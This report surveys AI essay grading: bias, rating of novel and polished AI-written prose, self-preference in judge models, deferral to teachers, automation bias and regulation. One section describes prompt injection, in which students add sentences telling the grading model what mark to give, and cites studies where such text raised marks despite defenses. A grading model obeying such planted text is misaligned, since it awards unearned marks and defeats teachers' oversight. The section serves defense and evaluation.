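Studies have found both harsh and generous essay scoring by AI models. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) found that scoring systems built on DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which are smaller models than those behind today's chatbots, marked strong second-language writers too low. A different training method reduced this bias by 39.9 percent. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT model was more generous than human raters to writers from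 four language backgrounds, and most generous to German speakers.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), on French language tests, found no overall bias by language, gender or task. A small bias appeared in only one of ten trained versions of the system, and only among essays on which the human raters agreed poorly. But averages can hide individual cases. One writer had replaced "e" with "è" throughout. A native reader could follow the text easily, but the system had difficulty with it.

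A buyer therefore can't assume that a tool is biased against second-language writers, or that it isn't. If the gap between the tool's mark and the teacher's has a standard deviation of 8 points out of 100, a school needs about 110 essays from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference in how the tool treats them. If speakers of a dialect instead write the same answers in both dialect and standard English, and the tool varies between runs as much as FelloFish does, about 27 pairs are enough. The speakers should write both versions themselves, because dialect that software produces from standard English tends to understate the effect, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*.

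A school can score content and language separately and leave out the language score where the subject doesn't call for it. This removes the intended penalty for language, but the tool may still misread an essay and score its content too low. Vendors can train the tool on essays from the groups concerned. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that adjusting the model's internal calculations while it runs shifted its preference for standard English more than prompts or fine-tuning did. This requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a closed model can't do it.

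### Whether models can judge novelty

Some researchers think the trouble with unusual answers comes from how language models work. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) gave a model one solved and one unsolved problem. The model did well on the first and made no progress on the second. The study concludes that language models can reproduce reasoning that resembles known arguments but can't reliably extend it into new domains, and it calls this a structural limitation.

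Later results in 2026 refute that as a general claim. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction.

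Finding a new proof and marking one are different tasks, but the proof checker can be used for both. It accepts any valid proof, however unusual, because it checks each step and needs no reference solution. It could check the student's rectangle argument in the same way once someone had translated it into the checker's language. Programming allows a weaker check, in which software runs a student's program on test cases regardless of how the program works. Where software can check correctness, novelty therefore doesn't prevent marking in principle, provided that the translation or the tests are sound.

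A proof checker can't check an essay, and the evidence on grading essays is less favorable. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model's ratings of creative writing correlated at only 0.159 with human reviewers' ratings. When a plot had to score at least 4 for both logic and originality to count as creative, the model's scores qualified 3 of the 150 plots that people considered creative. A lower threshold would have accepted more plots but wouldn't have improved the correlation. On a problem-solving task, asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" changed the model's overall preferences.

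Better design may help. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes a system for scoring creativity tasks in which one model analyzes the work and another judges it. Agreement stayed above 0.6 whichever models the researchers combined, and the scores depended less on length than when a model scored the work directly. The tasks differ from school essays, so the results justify testing the method on essays but don't show that it would work there.

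Human markers are a weak standard too. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts without a point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on an 18-point scale. In the physics study, the markers hardly agreed about which essays were better. Neither set of markers was judging originality in particular, but unexpected arguments are unlikely to make agreement easier. Part of the difficulty with original essays therefore comes from grading itself, whether a person or a tool does it.

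Averaging the marks of several human markers makes them more reliable. When 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, a single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of all 17 had 0.96. Adding more models may not help in the same way, because averaging does not remove any bias they share. Nagl reports a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which the grading rules did not cover a point and the three examiners disagreed about how to interpret them. Of 26 models, 22 gave marks that fit or nearly fit the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible.

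Suppose a student argues that a river town floods because people felt safe building on low ground behind its flood wall, but the rubric lists only rainfall, soil and forest clearing. A looser criterion, such as "explains a human cause and supports it with evidence," lets the tool credit the argument. The tool can also check whether the essay answers the question and whether it contradicts itself. Two good teachers may still disagree about whether the argument deserves a 3 or a 5. To settle the mark fairly, a school will learn more from a second teacher than from running the tool ten more times.

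## High marks for machine-like wording and for text that addresses the grader

AI grading can give some texts more marks than they have earned, just as it can give an unusual answer fewer. A student might submit a smooth, well-organized flood essay that never explains why the town floods, and the model may mark it highly because it resembles good work. Another student might add a sentence to a weak essay telling the grading tool what mark to give, and the model may follow it as if the teacher had written it.

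The German tests raised both suspicions through copied example sentences, a single ChatGPT essay and Edaira's score of 92.7 percent for a text without an argument.

A school can test whether a tool favours smooth prose with ten student essays. A chatbot rewrites each essay in smoother language, and a teacher checks that the ideas haven't changed. The tool grades every version four times. Two colleagues divide the same texts between them and mark them, so that neither sees both versions of an essay. If the rewriting raises the tool's marks more than the colleagues' marks, the tool is overrating smooth prose. With FelloFish's typical variation, chance would rarely move the average difference between the tool's marks for the two versions by more than 2 points out of 100. To test whether the tool rewards text that addresses the grader, the teacher adds a sentence of that kind to a few weak sample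 texts and compares their marks with several gradings of the originals.

### How e-rater marked AI-written essays

The best evidence about polish comes from e-rater, an older kind of scoring program that measures features such as grammatical errors, punctuation and word length, and isn't a language model. ETS uses it alongside trained people to score essays on its GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. E-rater's developers calibrated it on essays written by people.

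For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters marked them from 0 to 6 without knowing that AI had written any of them, and e-rater scored the same essays. The table shows the average scores for six of the models.

| Model that wrote the essays | Human raters | e-rater |
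|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Mistral (7B) | 3.85 | 4.53 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater scored essays from all ten models higher than the human raters did. The gap was between 0.30 and 0.79 points for nine models and 2.22 for the weakest, Llama 1. On the GRE scale, a 2 means "seriously flawed" and a 4 means "adequate." The paper relies on earlier research to show that e-rater agrees well with people on human-written essays.

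Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains the gap. Students who write with good grammar and clear organization usually reason well too, so a program can use language to estimate reasoning. That link doesn't hold for AI-written text. Suppose 30 percent of a teacher's mark depends on language and 70 percent on reasoning. A student with 5 for language usually has about 5 for reasoning, so a program that measures only language predicts the mark well. An AI-written essay with 6 for language and 3 for reasoning deserves 3.9, but the program predicts about 6.

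Any scorer, not only a language model, can therefore have this fault if it learned from essays in which polish and quality went together. Language models may have learned the same association. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' marks correlated with many more surface features of the assignments than the human marks did.

### Whether models favor their own writing

Research on language models has concentrated on the narrower question of whether a model that compares two answers favors the one it wrote. Counting how often it picks its own answer is misleading, because that answer may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore had three other models judge the same pairs. They measured the bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer, minus the share in which the three others chose it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the three models'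 joint verdict matched the human judges' verdict 74 percent of the time.

The bias was much smaller in larger models. It was 41.7 percentage points for a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that most of the bias measured in such studies comes from the judge's uncertainty about which answer is correct, not from a preference for its own writing. A judge that gets a question wrong and then prefers its wrong answer to a correct one may be unable to tell which is correct. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that one almost as often, authorship couldn't be the reason. When they repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues,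 the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6 percent of the measured bias on average.

Some bias remained, even in large models. On a multiple-choice test, the largest Qwen2.5 model still favored its own wrong answers by 19.3 points, against 2.8 for the smallest one tested. This fits the earlier result because Chen and colleagues averaged over all pairs, while Roytburg and colleagues counted only those in which the model's answer was worse. Large models produce fewer such pairs.

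So when a tool gives a high mark to a fluent wrong answer, the more likely cause is that the model didn't recognize the error. In that case, providing a correct reference answer is a better remedy than disguising the style. But these studies mainly compared models with one another, not with students. Chen and colleagues' method uses models as its reference judges, so it would miss a preference for machine-like text over a teenager's prose if all models shared it.

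In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for Estonia's final-year school exam and then mark them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points and one 26 points. It gave 764 students' essays an average of 18.2 points, while two human markers gave them an average of 13.95.

This could be a preference, but the essays may also have been good. The researchers had given GPT-4.1 a version of the rubric as writing advice, and no person marked the 20 essays. Fifteen of the 27 points are for vocabulary, syntax, spelling, punctuation and formatting, where a language model makes few mistakes. The real exam gives more weight to content.

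### Familiar wording, later training and length

Models may give machine-written text higher marks because it is familiar to them. Zhong and colleagues measured how surprising each essay was to GPT-2, a small language model, and found the AI-written essays much less surprising than the human ones. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by having another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive or humorous style. The bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in one Llama model and from 8.4 to 5.9 in a Qwen model, so style explains part of the bias but not all.

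Training on human preferences is another possible cause, since it rewards answers that people find well put. But Chen and colleagues found the bias in models that had only learned to predict text, and later training didn't generally make it worse. In one comparison, the bias in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.6 points before that training to 0.2 points after it. The training may still raise marks for polished text in general, which this measure wouldn't detect.

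Models that compare answers also tend to favor longer ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines this pattern. Scoring features can also measure length under other names. In e-rater, "organization" is the logarithm of the number of sections in an essay's argument, and "development" is the logarithm of their average length. Their sum is the logarithm of the essay's total length. By this calculation, the human GRE essays had about 600 words and GPT-4o's about 520, so length is unlikely to explain why e-rater overrated the AI essays.

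### What the fixes for style achieve

Instead of marking each essay, a tool can ask the model which of two essays is better and build a ranking from many such comparisons. This avoids overly harsh marking, but it doesn't remove a preference for style. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing pairs amplifies models' biased preferences. The order of the texts also affects the result. Chen and colleagues tested three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each reversed its verdict on more than 45 percent of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Newer models may do better, but a vendor would still have to run each comparison in both orders, which means 870 requests to compare every pair in a class of 30.

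*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) reported that letting the model reason before it chooses reduced the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, reasoning helped in some cases, but the bias of the Qwen models seemed to increase.

Criteria that cover only content limit how many points polished writing can earn directly. They work only if the model judges content separately from language, but in the Spanish computer science study the scores for separate criteria rose and fell together. There seem to be no published measurements of how much such criteria lower the marks of polished but empty essays.

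The tool could also rewrite every essay in the same plain style before it grades the content, and take the language score from the original. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the preference. But a rewriting model can correct a student's mistake or change the point of an awkward sentence, so the tool may grade an essay the student didn't write. Rewriting also requires an extra request per essay.

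E-rater was trained on human marks, but only for essays written by people, so it could not learn that faultless prose sometimes contains little thought. A vendor also needs human marks for AI-written and AI-polished essays, from markers who don't know which are which, and has to add new ones as AI writing changes. A later version of the GRE study, *AI-generated Essays*, also calls for features that capture deeper thinking and for new weights on the existing ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from AI-written essays wouldn't work, because e-rater's excess ranged from 0.30 to 2.22 points depending on which model had written the essay.

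Where the rules forbid AI, Hao suggests screening out AI-written essays before scoring. In the GRE study, programs trained to recognize a particular model's essays were right 91 to 99.7 percent of the time. Those figures are for unedited AI text, and Zhong and colleagues expect lower accuracy once people revise it. Screening also doesn't address students who have learned to write in the same style.

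A preference for polish is therefore a reducible error. It varies widely between models, and changes in training and style reduce it. The way language models work does not force them to give high marks to fluent but empty essays.

### Why a model can follow a student's sentence

Text that addresses the grader exploits a more basic weakness, which is that the model receives the teacher's instructions and the student's work as one continuous text. Even the markers that separate them are text. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, so a sentence in the essay that reads like an instruction can change the mark. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

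Older software had a flaw that looks similar, known as SQL injection. A visitor to a website could type a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the website's own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting the kind of solution used for SQL injection to work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token. He thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection completely, and advises them to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk,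 a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

He describes the model as a deputy that outsiders can confuse, meaning that people without its authority can trick it into using that authority for them. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, which is close to grading. A student has no authority to award marks, but can write text meant to trick the grading tool into awarding them.

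### Tests on grading tools

Karjus and colleagues tried this on 100 randomly chosen essays by Estonian ninth graders. They added the same sentence to each one and had GPT-4.1 mark them, using a prompt with no protection against it. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and individual gains ranged from 2 to 16. Without the sentence, the model's average for all the ninth-grade essays was about 18, so the average gain was roughly 70 percent of the points still available. Every essay gained even though the model marked each of the nine criteria in a separate request, so splitting up the rubric does not protect against this.

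In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 30 questions from artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each. The added texts had to work without any knowledge of the question, the rubric or the model, as they would have to for a student in an exam, and even simple ones raised marks.

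The study also tested defenses, but the graders remained vulnerable with them in place. Some defenses were instructions, placed at different points in the prompt, that warned the grading model about such text. Others were separate models that screened the student's answer before grading and the grader's reasons afterward.

Li, Filippov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mark rose at all, and measured the average rise separately. Some marks would rise without an attack, because marks vary between runs. A school that repeats the test should therefore judge an attack by the average rise, or by how far a mark rises above the highest of several gradings of the original text.

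### Making the attacks rarer and less harmful

Clearly marking off the student's text does help. David C cites Microsoft research in which this made attacks harder. He warns against blocking particular phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction, and against products whose makers claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

A filter can also flag honest students' work. An essay about computer security may quote such an instruction, and a persuasive speech is full of commands to its audience. If 1 script in 500 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest scripts, then among 10,000 scripts it will flag 18 attacks and about 100 honest scripts. A flagged script should therefore go to a teacher, not be marked down or rejected automatically.

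Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that after a successful attack, the grader's reasons often included a remark about following a new instruction. A tool that stores these reasons can also search them for such remarks. This won't catch every attack, and it requires the vendor to have access to the model's reasons.

Vendors can do more to limit the possible damage. David C passes on a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. In a school, the model therefore shouldn't be able to open other students' work, send messages or change the gradebook while it reads an essay. Grading each essay in a separate request also keeps one student's sentence from affecting the next student's mark. Taken strictly, the rule also means that a model that has read a student's text shouldn't be able to enter a mark, because students may not enter their own.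 Its mark stays a proposal until a person or program that the text can't influence confirms it.

### Which designs keep the weakness

This is a limit in principle for a tool that relies on a language model alone. The argument for this assumes that the model receives instructions and student work in one stream and treats them the same way, as current models do. The argument would not apply to a future model that kept them apart, and David C says only that it is very possible that no complete solution exists.

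| What decides the mark | Effect of text that addresses the grader | Effect of polished but thin prose |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the student's work | Can raise the mark, though defenses may make this rarer | Can raise the mark, though better training can reduce this |
| A formula based on measured features, such as e-rater | None as an instruction | Raises the mark if the training essays contained no such prose |
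| Software that checks the result, such as tests of a program | None | None |

The formula can't follow injected instructions, but students can still game it. Karjus and colleagues point out that adding needless technical terms can inflate a measure of vocabulary. They also trained simple formulas on the language criteria of the Estonian essays, and these came about as close to the human marks as the language models did, or closer. A vendor could use such formulas for spelling and punctuation and keep the language model for content, so that an injected sentence could change fewer of the points.

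Fine-tuning may also help. Habibullah and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly reacted to harsh instructions in the prompt, so they might also react less to instructions written into an essay. The researchers didn't test this.

A teacher who reads the work notices an instruction to the grader at once. But a file can contain words that don't appear on the page, so the tool has to show the teacher the same text that the model received.

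Graders find it harder to resist fluent prose. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature students marked six student essays and 24 essays by language models out of 100. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and every rater gave all of them full marks for spelling. The student essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the raters agreed only weakly about those qualities. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few student essays, and the models' essays may have deserved some of their lead.

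Other readers have been less impressed by AI-written essays. The GRE raters' average score for Llama 1's essays was less than half of e-rater's. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the rated quality of application essays rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but that AI-written essays were still penalized. Readers probably differ partly because they have to reward different things. A rubric that gives many points for faultless language will favor machine-like prose whether a person or a tool applies it, and a school can change the rubric without changing the tool.

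## What a teacher's review can and cannot catch

Vendors and regulators mostly agree that a person should check the tool's grades to catch the faults that remain. A teacher who reads every essay as carefully as before can catch whatever teachers normally catch, but then the tool saves little time. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Williamson (2026) describes adding human review without losing the efficiency as challenging.

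Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. Writing takes longer per word, but a tool that drafts the comments still leaves all the reading to the instructor. To save more time, the instructor has to read fewer essays or read them less closely.

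A school can test its review by planting errors. A colleague moves the tool's mark on 10 of 40 essays by a full grade, five up and five down. The teacher checks all 40 as usual, knowing the tool can be wrong but not that anyone has changed the marks. The school counts how many of the ten the teacher corrects, and restores the original marks before students see them. *EduPanel* (2026) used a similar design with 12 experts who rated teaching videos, first alone and then with AI scores, some of which the researchers had moved by at least two points.

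### How deferral works

With deferral, the tool keeps the grades that are probably right and passes the other essays to the teacher. It needs a confidence signal to do this, a number for each essay that predicts whether the grade is right. Asking the model how sure it is works poorly. Corsi and colleagues found the answers uninformative, and the confidence labels in the notebook study sometimes changed between runs. Disagreement between several models is another possible signal, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that it adds no expense if the models all mark the work anyway. On their essays, however, using disagreement to choose which ones to pass to the teacher did worse than choosing at random.

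*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains that a grading tool's confidence scores should match how often it is right. If the tool gives 100 grades a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. The study found that larger models improved more in accuracy than in this match, so a school can't assume that a more accurate grader is also better at flagging its own mistakes.

The vendor or school then sets a threshold, using essays that teachers have already marked. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes a system by Funayama and colleagues that chooses the threshold so that errors among the grades it keeps stay within a limit. Another system chooses the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, the share of wrong grades deferred plus the share of right grades kept, minus 1. A threshold that defers 90 percent of the wrong grades and keeps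 60 percent of the right ones scores 0.50. One that defers 60 percent of the wrong grades and keeps 95 percent of the right ones scores 0.55, although it lets four times as many wrong grades through. For a final exam, a school would probably prefer the first threshold.

A confidence threshold is only valid for the model and the kind of work used to set it, so the school has to check it again after an update. Some essays should go to the teacher however confident the tool is. In AlGhamdi's exam, the tool's marks averaged 0.68 points out of 20 higher than the human's, which matters most for students near a grade boundary.

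The teacher marks the essays the tool defers and a random sample of the others, because the tool can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), the teacher's corrections also become training data, so that the model can gradually handle more cases alone. If the teacher leaves a wrong grade uncorrected, the training presumably reinforces the error.

### Checking 120 essays

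Suppose a tool grades 120 essays and gets 12 of them badly wrong. It refers 30 essays to the teacher, including 8 of those 12. The other 90 include the remaining 4, and the teacher reads 10 of the 90, chosen at random.

If four of the 90 essays have bad grades, a teacher who reads a random sample of 10 has a 62 percent chance of missing all four, or (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ÷ (90 × 89 × 88 × 87), and a 38 percent chance of finding at least one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the teacher would have to read 47 essays. The table assumes that the teacher recognizes every bad grade among the essays read.

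| What the teacher reads | Essays read | Bad grades found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 essays chosen at random | 30 | 3 |
| The 30 deferred essays | 30 | 8 |
| The deferred essays and 10 others | 40 | 8.4 |
| The deferred essays and 47 others | 77 | 10.1 |
| Every essay | 120 | 12 |

Deferral is worth having here because it finds more than twice as many bad grades as random reading does for the same work. The sample of 10 adds almost nothing to that total, but it is meant to measure how many errors get past the tool. A single sample is too small even for this, because if the teacher finds no bad grade in it, there could still be as many as 22 among the 90, at 95 percent confidence. After ten sets of essays, the teacher has read 100 that the tool was confident about, and if all of those grades were sound, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent. Combining samples this way works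 only if the tool and the kind of task have stayed the same.

### A chemistry exam at ETH Zurich

Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tested a rule for choosing which AI marks a person should review. OpenAI's o4-mini graded 13,616 answers from 296 students on a real exam at ETH Zurich. Teaching assistants had graded the same answers separately. Earlier studies suggested that AI rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, so the AI's mark stood if it awarded at least a certain share of the points. Otherwise, the answer would go to a person.

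| Share of points needed for the tool's mark to stand | Answers the tool keeps | Of these, marked lower than by the assistants | Marked higher than by the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no deferral) | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| Half | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| 80 percent | 28% | 1% | 22% |
| All | 27% | 0% | 20% |

With the threshold at half the points, the tool's marks differed from the assistants' on 36 percent of the answers it kept, compared with 38 percent without deferral. Deferral hardly made the kept marks more accurate. It mainly shifted the errors so that most favored the student. The differences were usually small, averaging 0.18 points per answer. Some arose because the assistants gave credit for sensible attempts that the rubric didn't cover.

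Appeals rarely correct errors in the student's favor, because few students complain about points they haven't earned. In one case, the tool gave full marks to a reaction equation with the wrong charges. Appeals are a weak check on harsh marks too. Only about a third of the students in the course looked at their graded papers, and they found very few errors.

Another filter used a statistical model to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the rest of the exam, and to predict what share of the points the student would get. The tool's mark stood if it was within 50 percentage points of the prediction. This kept 85 percent of the answers, but the share of marks that exactly matched the assistants' stayed at 64 percent. This kind of filter also misses errors that fit the prediction, such as when the tool wrongly gives a weak student no points for a hard question,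 so nobody checks them.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate that the assistants' grading cost about $2,250 for these students, and that it would have cost $1,225 if the tool had handled half the answers. The second figure assumes that grading the other half would take the assistants half the time. It also leaves out scanning, which cost the equivalent of $1,400 because senior staff did it. With scanning included, the tool would have cost more than it saved, though a school that already scans its exams avoids this expense.

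There seem to be no published trials that measure both how deferral affects teachers' marking time and how many errors get through. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks agreed with carefully checked human marks for more than 91 percent of tens of thousands of answers, and people reviewed the low-confidence ones. The association, which represents the industry, doesn't say how many answers people reviewed or how long it took.

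### When teachers see the machine's mark

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested for it in 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and the others saw work that deserved a 2. A label said that either a colleague or an AI system had given the suggested mark. The teachers then gave their own marks.

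| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, for harsh marks. The difference for generous marks could be due to chance. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) concludes from this that teachers defer to AI when its errors hurt students. The article is right about the label's effect, but generous marks stayed further from the fair mark than harsh ones, regardless of who was said to have given them.

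The label's effect is also small next to the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers removed only about half of this harsh error, even though they could have read it off the list. Some of the remaining error may reflect their own views on what the work deserved, but we can't tell how much because no group marked it without a suggested mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment with schoolteachers, includes such a group.

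Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI. The label's effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. The teachers most enthusiastic about the tool may therefore not be its most careful reviewers. Real essays have no list of correct answers, which could make teachers rely on the tool more or read more critically.

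In the example with 120 essays, suppose the teacher sees the tool's grades on the deferred essays and corrects only six of the eight bad ones. The two missed grades raise the number of bad grades that reach students from four to six. The remedy is to hide the tool's grade until the teacher has entered one. For deferred essays this takes hardly any extra time, because the teacher has to read them anyway. Ofqual's working paper, as quoted by Wonkhe, says that marking in parallel "avoids anchoring," the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first number they see.

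A tool can also help without suggesting a mark. In pilots at the University of Zurich, software highlighted relevant passages and sorted the answers, while people did all the grading. Four of the five lecturers interviewed said they would definitely use such a tool. But highlighting can also influence a reader, as an experiment on AI-detection reports showed.

### What the text does not contain

The text of a paper alone can't settle who wrote it. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers graded the same course paper, which came with an invented AI-detection report. The paper's average score was 73 out of 100 when the report put the AI share at 7 percent, and 61 when it put the share at 87 percent. When the 87 percent report also highlighted suspicious sentences in red, the average was 52.

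A teacher who thinks a machine wrote the paper has a reason to mark down its originality. But the teachers in the study also rated its logical structure lower, though every group read the same text. The size of the effect may differ in ordinary marking, because the study used a single paper and two extreme detector percentages, and few of the teachers had used a detector before. A school should still keep a detector's result from whoever is marking the quality of the work. Senat Bremen considers such detectors too unreliable in any case. A teacher who has seen the drafts, or who asks the student to explain a paragraph, has better evidence of who wrote it.

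A grading tool also lacks information about what the class covered and how far a student has come. Suppose the student who wrote the flood essay missed the lessons on soil. The claim about clay is still wrong, but the student needs the lesson more than a comment. Greek teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues raised similar cases, including illness, learning difficulties and lessons lost because a teacher was absent. If teachers upload earlier essays and lesson notes, the tool could report that the student has moved from a 2 to a 3, but someone would still have to enter information about an illness.

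Better software doesn't make it easier to decide whether such facts should change the mark. Knowing the student can also distort a mark. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites research on racial and gender bias in teachers' grading, and on how teachers' earlier experience of a student influences their later marks. For an exam that certifies what a student can do, a marker who knows only the text may be fairer. A teacher's wider knowledge matters more for feedback, school reports and deciding what to teach next.

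### Who answers for a grade

Bremen forbids delegating grading to AI, and the teacher is responsible for the grade. Teachers may use software to help word feedback or draft the expected answers. Students or parents with reason to suspect that a tool did the grading can use the normal complaints procedure, but they will rarely be able to prove it from the text.

In England, Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI to be the sole marker for the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels. Its rules require human judgment, and it also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* notes that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the rule also covers Gateway assessments that schools and colleges mark. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over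 high-stakes marking. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same," according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The rule doesn't cover ordinary homework, which isn't part of a qualification.

A ban on AI as the sole marker does not specify how much a person has to do. A teacher who approves 120 grades in ten minutes has, at least formally, taken part in the marking. According to Williamson, a key regulatory question is what type and degree of human involvement is enough.

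UK universities have a particular reason to establish whether a lecturer or a model decided a mark. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, can't overrule academic judgment, so a student can't ask it for a higher mark. But Wonkhe argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. Whether one did is a question of fact, which the adjudicator can examine.

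The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Under the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and they should be aware of automation bias. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, schools in the EU have to rely mainly on national or regional rules such as Bremen's.

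### The tool as a second marker

A school can have the tool check the teacher's grades instead of the other way around. The teacher marks everything first, the tool then marks the same work, and someone rechecks the essays where the two differ most. The tool's grade can't influence the teacher's first mark, because the teacher hasn't seen it yet. Ofqual thinks AI is promising for this kind of quality assurance.

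The tool can catch slips that don't involve judgment, such as the wrongly clicked boxes in the geometry exam. In the chemistry exam, an assistant apparently misread Ti as Tl and gave a wrong answer full credit, but the tool graded it correctly. The sociology study also cites evidence that people grade less consistently when they mark many tests without a break, and proposes using AI to find these inconsistencies.

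The AI Act can exempt a system that only looks for departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions. Its introduction gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies. A tool that marks every essay itself may not qualify for the exemption.

Using an AI tool as a second marker saves no marking time, and it can flag too many essays. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models in the OpRaise project matched the human degree class only about half the time, so a university that reopened every mismatch would reopen about half the assignments. A school can first adjust the tool's marks if they are too harsh or too lenient overall, then reopen only the essays with the largest differences. For 120 essays, rereading the 12 with the largest differences adds a tenth to the reading. This check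 will miss any error the teacher and the tool share, such as a high mark for polished prose with little thought behind it.

Automation bias can also return at this stage, because a teacher who learns that the tool gave a lower mark may lower theirs. It is safer to give the essay to a colleague who sees neither mark. Working this way also keeps teachers in practice. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking, and Cvengros and Kortemeyer note that teaching assistants deepen their knowledge of a subject by grading difficult answers.
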